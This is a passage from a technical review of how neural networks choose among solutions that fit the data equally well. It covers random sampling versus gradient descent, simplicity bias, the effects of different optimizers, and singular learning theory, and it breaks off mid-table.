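Guess-and-check cannot go far beyond 32 examples. With ten classes and 600 examples, randomly guessed labels would all be correct with probability 10^−600. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 examples by estimating the number of solutions at each level of test accuracy, rather than waiting to find one by chance.

One study used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, and the prior treats them as equally likely. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training examples and Q test examples correctly, which physicists call a density of states. When A equals the number of training examples, the value of Q with the largest g is the test score of a typical random solution.

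The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk through the settings. If we already knew g, we could visit each setting with probability proportional to 1/g(A, Q), and the walk would spend equal time at every pair of accuracies, however rare. Since g is unknown, the algorithm corrects its estimate as it goes:

1. Set g to 1 for every pair of accuracies, start an empty tally of visits, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
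2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine in this study) and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Keep the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, go back to the old weights.
4. Multiply g for the current pair by f, and add one to that pair's tally.
5. When the tally is nearly even, for example when every pair has at least 80% of the average number of visits, clear it and replace f with its square root. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

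Step 4 makes the walk less likely to return to pairs of accuracies it has already visited often. If a million settings share one pair and only ten share another, the visits even out only when the estimate for the first is 100,000 times the estimate for the second, which is the ratio the researchers want to know.

Each step requires testing the network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped networks between the walks. They also restricted the walks to networks with at most five training errors and to a range of test accuracy about ten points wide. The longest run still took 645 hours.

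They tested three convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: a base model with 75,958 weights, a slightly deeper one with 76,282, and a wider one with 151,862. To train binary networks by gradient descent, they used a method that adjusts ordinary weights in the background and converts them to +1 or −1 whenever the network makes a prediction. These are the test accuracies for the base model on MNIST, in percent:

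| Method | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random solution | 28.5 | 66.6 | 75.0 |
| Gradient descent on all examples at once | 58.7 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| SGD | 55.9 | 78.3 | 81.7 |

The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. It was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 for all three networks on both datasets, but it did not always fall steadily. For the deeper model on MNIST, it rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate.

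Both methods clearly improve with more data, but the evidence that random sampling catches up with gradient descent is mixed and depends on how one measures the difference. With 30 examples, the typical random solution in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and this ratio rises to 2.2 with 600 examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio for the base model fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Random solutions with 600 MNIST examples were still less accurate than gradient descent with 300.

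Random sampling and gradient descent might not find the same functions even if they reached similar accuracy. Two networks that are each 75% accurate can disagree on as many as half of the test images. Examples on which two goals agree also can't distinguish between those goals, so the optimizer could still affect which one training selects after the average accuracies had converged.

These networks are also unusual in that they have more than 100 weights per training example, even with the largest training set, and each weight can take only two values, so the experiment does not test a Gaussian prior. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate geometric effects that are otherwise hard to observe, not to model modern large-scale training.

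### When random solutions do better

Other researchers have found that typical random solutions can generalize better than trained ones. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the Wang-Landau method on a small network with continuous weights. Typical solutions had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

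In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to larger networks. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy of a molecule, so they could use methods from molecular simulation. At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance of typical networks with the average result of many SGD runs.

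Typical networks did better at low training loss when classifying points on two spirals, predicting house prices or recognizing digits. They were slightly better or about equal when predicting a property of polymers from chemical formulas written as text. Typical networks also had a strong advantage in the test of a ten-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those of Peleg and Hein because Yang and colleagues used more data. But the digit experiment had only 250 training images, fewer than the 600 in Pakman and colleagues' largest experiments. What was unusual was the size of the network, which had just 362 weights. Dividing examples by weights gives a clearer pattern:

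| Experiment | Training examples | Weights | Examples per 1,000 weights | Better on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, digits | 250 | 362 | 691 | typical random |
| Yang and colleagues, house prices | 730 | 6,661 | 110 | typical random |
| Yang and colleagues, photographs | 2,500 | 43,604 | 57 | typical random |
| Yang and colleagues, polymers | 449 | 38,501 | 12 | typical random, slightly, or equal |
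| Pakman and colleagues, digits, base model | 600 | 75,958 | 8 | gradient descent |
| Yang and colleagues, wide spiral network | 250 | over 1 million | under 0.3 | about equal |

Random solutions lose their advantage as the number of examples per weight falls. This ratio doesn't fully explain the results, since gradient descent had no clear lead in the last row despite the very large network. The experiments also used different tasks, optimizers and kinds of weights, any of which could affect the comparison.

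Yang and colleagues tested spiral networks with widths from 30 to 1,000 units. The advantage of random solutions shrank as the network widened and disappeared at 1,000 units. Peleg and Hein found that SGD's lead over random solutions grew with width. Both results suggest that extra width helps gradient descent more than it helps random sampling, at least in these networks.

Gradient descent may generalize worse than random sampling in some cases because it reduces the loss too quickly. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* uses this idea to explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. The paper compares the rapid drop in loss to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass before its atoms can form a crystal. On this account, the optimizer traps the network in a solution that fits the training data but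 does not generalize.

Two networks can both generalize well but differ in how easily further training damages their performance, a difference that an ordinary test doesn't detect. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a common gradient-based optimizer, on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. After both kinds of network memorized new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

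### Why random solutions can generalize

Pakman and colleagues argue that large volumes are a consequence of the bias toward simple functions and do not by themselves explain generalization. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data, so the training set and the weights are not enough to determine it. They explain the role of simplicity by considering how many guesses guess-and-check needs.

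Suppose random weights produce the target function with probability p. Guess-and-check then takes at most 1/p guesses on average, because it stops when it draws the target, if not sooner. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that guess-and-check accepts such a function is at most about (1 − ε)^m / p. If p is 1/1,000 and ε is 10%, 100 examples reduce this chance to about 3%. The number of examples needed grows with log(1/p), so a random solution can generalize well even in a very large network if random weights often produce the target function.

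Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a related result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from a fixed range, keeping only the settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then with high probability the random solution's error rate is at most about

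wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The proof embeds the small network in the large one. The surplus weights can take a wide range of values without changing the output much, so the small network corresponds to an enormous volume of settings of the large one. This volume exceeds that of badly generalizing solutions once there are enough examples.

For a small network with w = 5 and d = 2 inside a large one with W = 100 and D = 10, the bound's numerator is 10,000, while the large network has roughly 100,000 weights. Even without the omitted factors, the bound gives no information with fewer than 10,000 examples, so it is compatible with the poor results of random sampling on small training sets. Madhow and Wang extend the proof to data in which some labels are wrong. The network must fit the wrong labels too, but if there are few enough of them, a random solution still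 agrees with the true function on most new inputs.

The theorem covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If two functions agree on that distribution, the theorem does not determine which of them a random solution computes.

### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a trained network's local volume, which is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior would land in a region around the network where the predictions are almost the same. They measure differences in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two networks assign identical probabilities, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats. The region contains all the weights reachable in a straight line from the trained network without crossing this limit.

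To estimate the volume of a region in weight space, researchers choose random directions from a point inside it and measure the distance r to the boundary in each one. With n weights and a uniform prior, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n, so the estimate is very sensitive to rare directions with a large r. With 1,000 weights, a direction whose r is 1% larger than another's contributes about 21,000 times as much to the average. A modest sample will probably miss the directions that contribute most.

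Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling more often from directions in which the predictions change slowly. For large networks, they identify these directions from numbers that the Adam optimizer already records during training, and then correct the average for the uneven sampling. The result is still probably too low, but the probability of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m.

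The region extends without limit in some directions, such as those that change only the weights of pixels that are always dark, so it can have infinite volume under a uniform measure. The researchers therefore measure it with the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights, which gives every region a finite probability.

Pythia 31M, a small language model, has an estimated local volume of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This is the probability that randomly sampled parameters would nearly reproduce this particular model's predictions, not the probability of finding any model that predicts text equally well. The small volume doesn't show that training reached an unusual solution, because that would require comparing it with the volumes of other solutions that fit equally well. The same comparison is needed when people use volume figures against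 counting arguments about scheming.

Scherlis and Belrose compared the local volumes of two image networks, each with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still had a low training loss but generalized worse, and its estimated local volume was smaller. Its estimated volume was also smaller when they compared predictions only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. Local volume could therefore provide information about a network beyond its behavior on those images.

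The poisoned network's volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training. It fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on the poisoned images and on ordinary test images began to diverge strongly. Pythia's local volume also fell as it learned. Scherlis and Belrose interpret a smaller volume as a more complex network, since it takes more information to specify a smaller region of weight space.

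The poisoned network's smaller estimated volume supports the claim that badly generalizing solutions occupy less space. It is weaker evidence about which solutions training finds, because the researchers had to change the training objective to get the bad one. The estimates could also understate the two networks' true volumes by different amounts, although the poisoned network's estimate was smaller with and without the improved sampling.

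### Strong and weak versions

The strongest form of the volume hypothesis is that training draws networks from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. One reason is that although SGD with suitable added noise would eventually sample from the posterior, it would take unrealistically long to explore a large network's weights.

The other reason is that random sampling and gradient descent produce different spreads in steep and shallow directions. Suppose the loss is ½hθ² in each of two directions, where θ is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The curvature is 1 in the shallow direction and 10 in the steep one. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior variance is 1/h, so it is 10 times as large in the shallow direction. Gradient descent without noise multiplies the starting variance by e^(−2ht) after time t. If both variances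 start at 1, the shallow one is about 66 million times as large as the steep one at t = 1.

Random noise can correct this only if it has the right form. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from a posterior if its noise were equally strong in all directions and did not change over the weight space. The temperature of that posterior would depend on the amount of noise. In practice, the noise is stronger in steep directions. If its variance were proportional to h in the example, the weights would spread equally in both directions, although the posterior variance is 10 times as large in one as in the other.

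Scherlis and Belrose find two weaker versions more plausible. One allows training to distribute weights unfairly within a low-loss region, as in this example, but expects it to reach each region in proportion to the region's total prior probability. The other compares two regions, A and B, that both have low training loss:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [R(A) / R(B)]

P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the region's prior probability, and R is the average factor by which training raises the probability of its weights. The equation is true by definition. Under the strong hypothesis, the last term is zero when the losses are equal. The weaker version only requires the volume term to be larger than the last term. For example, if A has a million times the volume of B but training favors the weights in B by a factor of 10,000, A is still 100 times as likely.

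Peleg and Hein's experiment is a counterexample even to this version if A contains the ordinary solutions to their digit task and B contains the much better ones. Random sampling usually produced ordinary solutions, so A had the larger volume, but SGD with standard starting weights usually reached the better ones. Scherlis and Belrose did not measure the last term in their own networks. They suggest estimating the total prior probability of the starting weights from which training leads to a given behavior. This would be very close to the probability that SGD produces that behavior.

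## Classifiers that can use either of two features

Someone sorting photographs of swans and bears could use color or shape. Color is easy to recognize but fails on polar bears, while shape takes more work but is almost always right. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce experiments in which two features of each input both predict the label. Because the researchers know both features in advance, they can remove the correlation between one of them and the label and see whether the network's answers change.

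### One cut or several

Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. In their simplest feature, which was linear, positive examples had values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separated them. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

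Their main dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each enough to predict the label perfectly. After training, the team shuffled feature values among the examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features changed neither their answers nor their confidence. The same happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide fully connected network ignored even 249 slab features. But when the team removed the linear feature, the networks learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

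The same thing happened with images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that use the photographs, so the dataset allows such solutions.

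Relying on one feature makes a network fragile. A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example, so a larger margin means that an input must change more before the answer flips. Combining 50 equally strong features gives a margin about 7 times (√50) as large as using one, but the networks relied on one and did not gain this protection. On the pictures, the team found a single small disturbance that fooled a network on many images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit half.

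Shah and colleagues also proved that networks with one hidden layer behave this way on a simplified dataset with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and random noise. Gradient descent puts almost all the weight on the linear feature even if it has a much smaller margin than the slab feature, so this preference for simple features is not a preference for large margins.

The networks used the simpler feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the 7-slab features predicted all of them. Fully connected networks still used only the linear feature and got about 95% of test examples right.

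### Paying for a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a network should give up a simple feature for a more accurate one. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a predictive rule and then send only the information that the rule leaves out. For N examples, the total cost is

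total bits = L + N × c

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and c is the average number of bits per label once the receiver has it. A label to which the rule gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive.

In a made-up example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time. If the label it predicts is given a probability of 0.75, encoding each label takes 0.415 bits when the shortcut is right and 2 bits when it is wrong, or 0.811 bits on average. A complex rule takes 600 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.286 bits per label. The sender could also list the labels without a rule, using one bit for each.

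| Examples | List the labels | Shortcut | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 181 | 629 |
| 700 | 700 | 668 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 911 | 886 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,156 | 2,032 |

With few examples, the cheapest option is to list the labels, which corresponds to a network that memorizes its training data. The shortcut becomes cheapest at about 530 examples. The complex rule overtakes it when its savings on the labels have paid for its longer description:

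N = (600 − 100) / (0.811 − 0.286) ≈ 950

In Bayesian terms, a description of L bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−L). The prior odds against the complex rule are therefore 2^500 to 1, and each example shifts the odds by about half a bit in its favor.

The formula may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept the 95% feature. That feature leaves one bit undetermined for a tenth of the labels, so the slabs save only 0.1 bits per example on average. If the slabs take 2,000 bits to describe, a network could learn them from somewhat more than 2,000 examples when they are the only predictive feature, but switching to them from the 95% feature would be worthwhile only after about 20,000. Shah and colleagues confirmed that their training set was large enough for the networks to learn the slabs alone, but this doesn't establish that it was large enough for the networks to switch.

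Predictions about real networks require a value for L. Marty and colleagues estimated it by training the network on larger and larger datasets in which only one feature predicts the label, then adding up the extra bits the network needed to encode new labels before it reached its final performance. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples, so its simplicity depends on the network and not on a choice of programming language.

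The images showed colored handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the color matched the label 75% of the time and the digit always did. Networks trained on small datasets relied on color, and those trained on larger ones relied on the digit. The switch came at about the predicted dataset size, though it was gradual, with networks using both features at intermediate sizes. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When the color was less reliable, the switch happened at a smaller dataset size, as the formula implies.

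This is good evidence that the account works for the networks tested, which had two hidden layers of 256 units and were all trained with the same optimizer. The agreement is not circular, because L was measured in separate training runs on single features. But those runs used the same architecture and optimizer as the networks whose feature use L predicted, and L might be low for different features under a different optimizer.

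### Adam and Muon

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared plain gradient descent with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore move nearly as far as those with large ones. In their main example, a point's first coordinate, x₁, predicts its class fairly well, and the distance of its second coordinate, x₂, from zero adds further information. They proved that, with unlimited data and a simplified loss, gradient descent learns to use only the sign of x₁. A simplified version of Adam also uses x₂, and in the limit of a very wide network its rule is approximately the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|. The two rules classify the point (−0.1, 1) differently.

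Adam also did better than SGD on six standard datasets with misleading features, including the combined digits and photographs. This suggested that SGD has a stronger simplicity bias than Adam, and that using Adam makes networks somewhat less likely to rely on shortcuts.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that the advantage can go the other way. Muon is a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix, splits the update into independent directions, and makes the steps in all of them the same size. In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a feature of strength s. If one feature has strength 4 and another has strength 1, the weaker one takes about four times as long, so for a while the network uses only the stronger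 one. Under a simplified version of Muon, the learned strength of each feature at time t is

min(t², s)

Both features reach strength 1 at t = 1, when the weaker one is complete, and the stronger one continues to 4 at t = 2.

To test this in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added to each handwritten digit one bright pixel whose position revealed the label. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel's position matched a different digit. The network trained with SGD more often classified images by the handwritten digit, while the one trained with Muon more often classified them by the pixel. A linear readout of the last hidden layer could recover either feature in both networks, so the networks differed in how strongly they relied on each feature.

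The rule "look at which pixel is lit" is much shorter than any description of ten handwritten digits, yet SGD favored the digits. Adam did worse than SGD in this original test. When the pixel was brighter, SGD relied on it more, and Muon recognized the digits better than SGD did. How easy a feature is for SGD therefore depends partly on how strong its signal is in the input, which can change without changing the rule.

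In another experiment, two solutions fit the training data equally well. A linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and had to produce the same four outputs through any of seven output channels. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. SGD learned one shared rule that also worked for the other 35. Simplified Muon fit the 14 just as well but failed on most of the rest. The data and architecture were the same, so the optimizer determined which solution training found.

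Small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, showed a similar difference between SGD and Muon. They learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Those trained with SGD could then handle steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, while those trained with Muon could not. But the SGD-trained transformers lost this ability when the researchers added layer normalization or fully connected layers, or switched to the usual cross-entropy loss. Large language models generally use all three, so the result is weak evidence about how they behave.

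Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, show that an optimizer's advantage can also depend on irrelevant inputs. In one of their tasks, the examples came from three groups, making up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. In each group, the label depended on a different pair of hidden signs. The inputs also contained a misleading cue and a great deal of random background noise. Zhang and Liu trained small networks normally and then repeated the training with the first-layer weights for the background fixed at their random starting values. The noise still entered the network, but training could no longer adjust how the first layer responded to it. These are the accuracies on the rarest group, in percent:

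| Optimizer | All weights trained | Background weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 55.6 | 84.9 |
| Adam | 56.0 | 88.6 |
| Muon | 67.6 | 84.4 |

Muon's 12-point lead over SGD disappeared, even though the rule and the group frequencies were unchanged. Part of the apparent preference for learning rare patterns was a difference in how the optimizers handled the noise. Zhang and Liu chose the learning rate separately for each condition, so they compared tuned training procedures, not single update steps.

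They also trained networks on parity tasks with no shortcut or extra noise inputs. All three optimizers could learn parities of up to eight signs. With ten signs, SGD with momentum reached 84.8% accuracy, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%, and with thirteen or more, all three were close to chance. SGD did best on the hardest rules that any of them could partly learn, which we wouldn't expect if it simply had the strongest preference for easy functions.

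### Transformers and multilayer perceptrons

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares architectures on parity tasks. In these tasks, the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input digits contains an odd number of 1s. Adding digits makes a feature harder to learn, and flipping some labels makes it less reliable, so the experimenter can set each feature's difficulty and reliability separately.

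Transformers did better with unreliable features, and multilayer perceptrons (ordinary fully connected networks) did better with long ones. With noisy labels, the perceptrons often memorized their training examples, while the transformers tended to learn the parity. These differences may not come from the architecture alone, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and used dropout, weight decay and a different learning rate.

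The architectures behaved much more alike when they could use either of two features. One feature was an eight-digit parity that matched the label 85% of the time. The other was a parity of 6 to 12 digits that matched it between 50% and 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures used the more predictive feature in every case, as the compression account would predict once there is enough data for a rule's accuracy to outweigh its complexity.

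But more data did not always help. Paren combined five short parities that were each right 60% of the time with one longer parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures generally failed to use the longer parity when it had ten or more digits. Training on new examples at every step improved the perceptrons but often made the transformers worse.

This seems to happen because transformers learn more slowly from varied data. On a single 18-digit parity, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples reached 75.7% on test data. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it reached only 50.1% and did not fit its training data either. With ten times as many steps, it reached 100% on both training and test data. The compression account compares rules that a network has had time to learn, so it does not cover training runs that stop too early.

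When training stops can affect which feature an image network uses, too. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited photographs so that the values of each pixel followed the distribution found in another class, while the original object remained recognizable. Early in training, networks tended to assign the edited photographs to that other class, and did so most often at about 500 steps. Later they relied more on how pixels vary together.

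Noise in the inputs creates a different problem for transformers. Suppose the intended rule is to output 1 only if three digits are all 1, but each digit in the training data has a 25% chance of being flipped. When the noisy input is 111, the probability that all three digits were originally 1s is only 0.75³, or 42%. Always outputting 0 is therefore the best rule for the noisy data, although it is wrong for the clean input 111.

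In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that this often happens with randomly chosen rules. The best rule for noisy inputs was often less sensitive to single-digit changes than the true rule, and rarely more sensitive. Transformers already favor functions of low sensitivity, so they did almost as well as possible on noisy data but usually failed to learn the true rule. Parity, and majority over an odd number of digits, are exceptions, because the true rule is also the best one for noisy inputs. The same bias toward simple functions helped transformers do well on those tasks, and on majority the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in sequence.

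### When the simple feature is the intended one

In Marty and colleagues' first experiment, color was the shortcut and the digit was the intended feature, so more data led to the intended solution. They also built a task where more data led away from the intended solution. The digit now matched the label only 85% of the time. Color could predict the label exactly, but its meaning was reversed in half of the images, and a watermark at the edge of each image showed which meaning applied. To use color, a network had to learn 100 different watermark patterns.

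The digit was the simpler feature and the only one that would still work on images with unfamiliar watermarks. As the training set grew, the networks first relied more on the digit, then switched to the watermarks, which saved about 0.6 bits per label. A developer who measured accuracy only on images with familiar watermarks would have seen the switch as an improvement.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) found a similar trade-off in CLIP models, which are larger networks trained to match images with text. They varied the models' simplicity bias by changing the smoothness of the units or the scale of the normalization layers. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from unfamiliar sources, while more complex models held up better against attacks designed specifically for them.

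These experiments suggest that which feature a network uses depends on the amount of data, the optimizer and the architecture together. The simpler feature may be either the intended one or the shortcut.

A network may still rely on a shortcut even if a few training examples lack it. Dragutinović and colleagues repeated their experiment with the revealing pixel missing from 5% or 10% of the training images. At their best during training, all the networks could read digits almost perfectly without the pixel. But a bright enough pixel still lowered their accuracy when it pointed to the wrong digit, most of all for networks trained with SGD.

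## Equal-loss solutions in singular learning theory

In the compression account, a network switches from a simple rule to a more accurate one once the accurate rule saves more bits on the labels than its longer description adds. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, has a similar formula for Bayesian networks, but it measures complexity by how precisely the weights must be set instead of by description length.

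### Counting near-optimal weights

Many settings of a neural network's weights can compute the same function. For example, if all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Classical statistics assumes that the best weights form a single point and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. Statisticians call a model singular when this assumption fails, as it does for neural networks.

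Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares the losses w² and a²b². They correspond to the lines y = wx and y = abx when the true slope is zero. The first loss has one best point, w = 0. The second is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so its best points form two crossing lines. The table adds an ordinary bowl in two weights, a² + b². If we draw each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, these are the shares of draws whose loss stays below a given limit:

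| Limit on the loss | w² | a²b² | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.0079 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.000079 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0079 | 0.00000079 |

Each time the limit falls by a factor of 100, the share falls by a factor of 10 for w², 100 for the bowl, and only 6 or 7 for a²b². Watanabe proved that for a small excess loss ε, the volume of near-optimal weights follows the pattern

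V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

When we count only the weights near one solution, λ is that solution's local learning coefficient. The whole number m makes a smaller correction. For w², λ is 1/2, and for the two-weight bowl it is 1. For a²b², λ is 1/2 with m = 2, so λ is the same as for a single weight w, even though there are two weights. A bowl in d weights has λ = d/2, and singular solutions can have a much smaller λ. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerated loss is halved.

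A flat prior over weights changes when we relabel the weights, as the lines y = wx showed. The coefficient λ avoids this problem because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible relabeling, as Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

### The free energy formula

Take a small region of weights around a solution. Its free energy F is the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, added up over the region:

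F = −log ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. For a large number n of independent training examples, Watanabe's formula is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss per example, so nL measures how badly it fits the data. The second term, λ log n, measures how precisely the weights must be set. With n examples, weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n have similar likelihoods. The weights that remain plausible therefore have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. The formula leaves out a term in log log n and a remainder that does not grow with n.

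Suppose that a simple and a complex solution have the same loss, and that the simple one's coefficient is lower by 5. With a million examples, the simple solution's advantage under the formula is 5 × log 1,000,000, or about 69 nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7), so the odds are 10^30 to 1 in favor of the simple solution.

Now suppose that the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.0001 per example. The advantages, in nats, are:

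| Examples | Simple solution, from λ | Complex solution, from loss | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46 | 1 | simple, 45 |
| 100,000 | 58 | 10 | simple, 48 |
| 670,000 | 67 | 67 | about even |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 100 | complex, 31 |
| 10,000,000 | 81 | 1,000 | complex, 919 |

The posterior favors the complex solution only after about 670,000 examples. If the losses are exactly equal, it never does, and more data strengthens its preference for the simple solution. Watanabe calls this competition between regions of parameter space "internal model selection."

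As shown earlier, examples on which two functions agree leave the posterior odds between those exact functions unchanged. The odds between regions can still change, because each region also contains many functions that only approximate its solution. As data accumulate, they rule out these approximations faster around the complex solution, because its weights can vary less without raising the loss.

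### Where the prior density enters

A Gaussian and a Laplace prior give a solution the same λ, as does any prior whose density near the solution is neither zero nor infinite. Such a prior's density affects only the remainder. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) quotes a version of the formula for ordinary bowl-shaped minima in which the prior contributes log 1/p(w), which does not depend on n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and also lists the prior among the lower-order terms. Changing the architecture, however, can change λ, because it changes which weights give which functions.

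If the prior's density matters only at constant order, its influence should shrink relative to that of the geometry as data accumulate. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian networks discussed earlier, where replacing the Gaussian prior changed accuracy and robustness.

One explanation is that some solutions have the same loss and the same λ, so which one is favored still depends on the prior density. This is true of the equal and one-sided splits of the weight in the earlier example of two inputs that always agree. Similarly, the weights of pixels that are dark in every training image add nothing to λ, so the geometry doesn't favor any of their values.

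The other explanation is that the formula describes a limit in which n grows while the number of weights stays fixed. A remainder that is constant in n can still be enormous in a large network. Consider a weight θ that has a standard normal prior and adds only 0.00005θ² to the loss per example. Its exact contribution to the free energy is

½ log(1 + 0.0001n)

With 600 examples, the exact penalty for one such weight is 0.03 nats, whereas the leading term, λ log n, gives 3.2 nats. For 100,000 such weights, the totals are about 2,900 and 320,000 nats. The data have reduced each weight's variance by only 6%, so the prior still largely determines its value. With a million examples, the variance would fall by 99%.

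A network with more weights than training examples may have many weights like this. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, most individual weights had posteriors about as wide as their priors. The coefficient can therefore include directions that the data have hardly constrained, where the choice of density still matters.

The usual way of estimating λ cannot detect such effects. Researchers sample weights near the trained network at temperature log n and measure how much the loss rises on average. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of λ of about 72. A Gaussian centered on the trained weights keeps the sampler nearby, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes. This Gaussian replaces the original prior, so the estimate does not reflect the density engineers chose.

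### Changing which algorithm a network learns

Wang and Murfet tested whether they could control which of two algorithms a network learns by changing the algorithms' coefficients. They used a task from Li and colleagues, in which small transformers decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. Two algorithms therefore classify every training example correctly. Nested checks the nesting, while Equal-Count only compares the two totals. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which one it learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

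Wang and Murfet used 30 trained networks to estimate how giving extra weight to each training string would change each algorithm's coefficient. Strings such as "(())))", correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, seemed to raise the coefficient of Nested. Strings such as "))(())", which have nearly equal totals but more closing than opening parentheses through most of a left-to-right count, seemed to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count. Both algorithms reject both kinds of string, so adding more of them does not make either algorithm more accurate than the other.

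They then generated more strings of each kind, made two new training sets, and trained 100 networks on each set:

| Training set | Measured change in the coefficients | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
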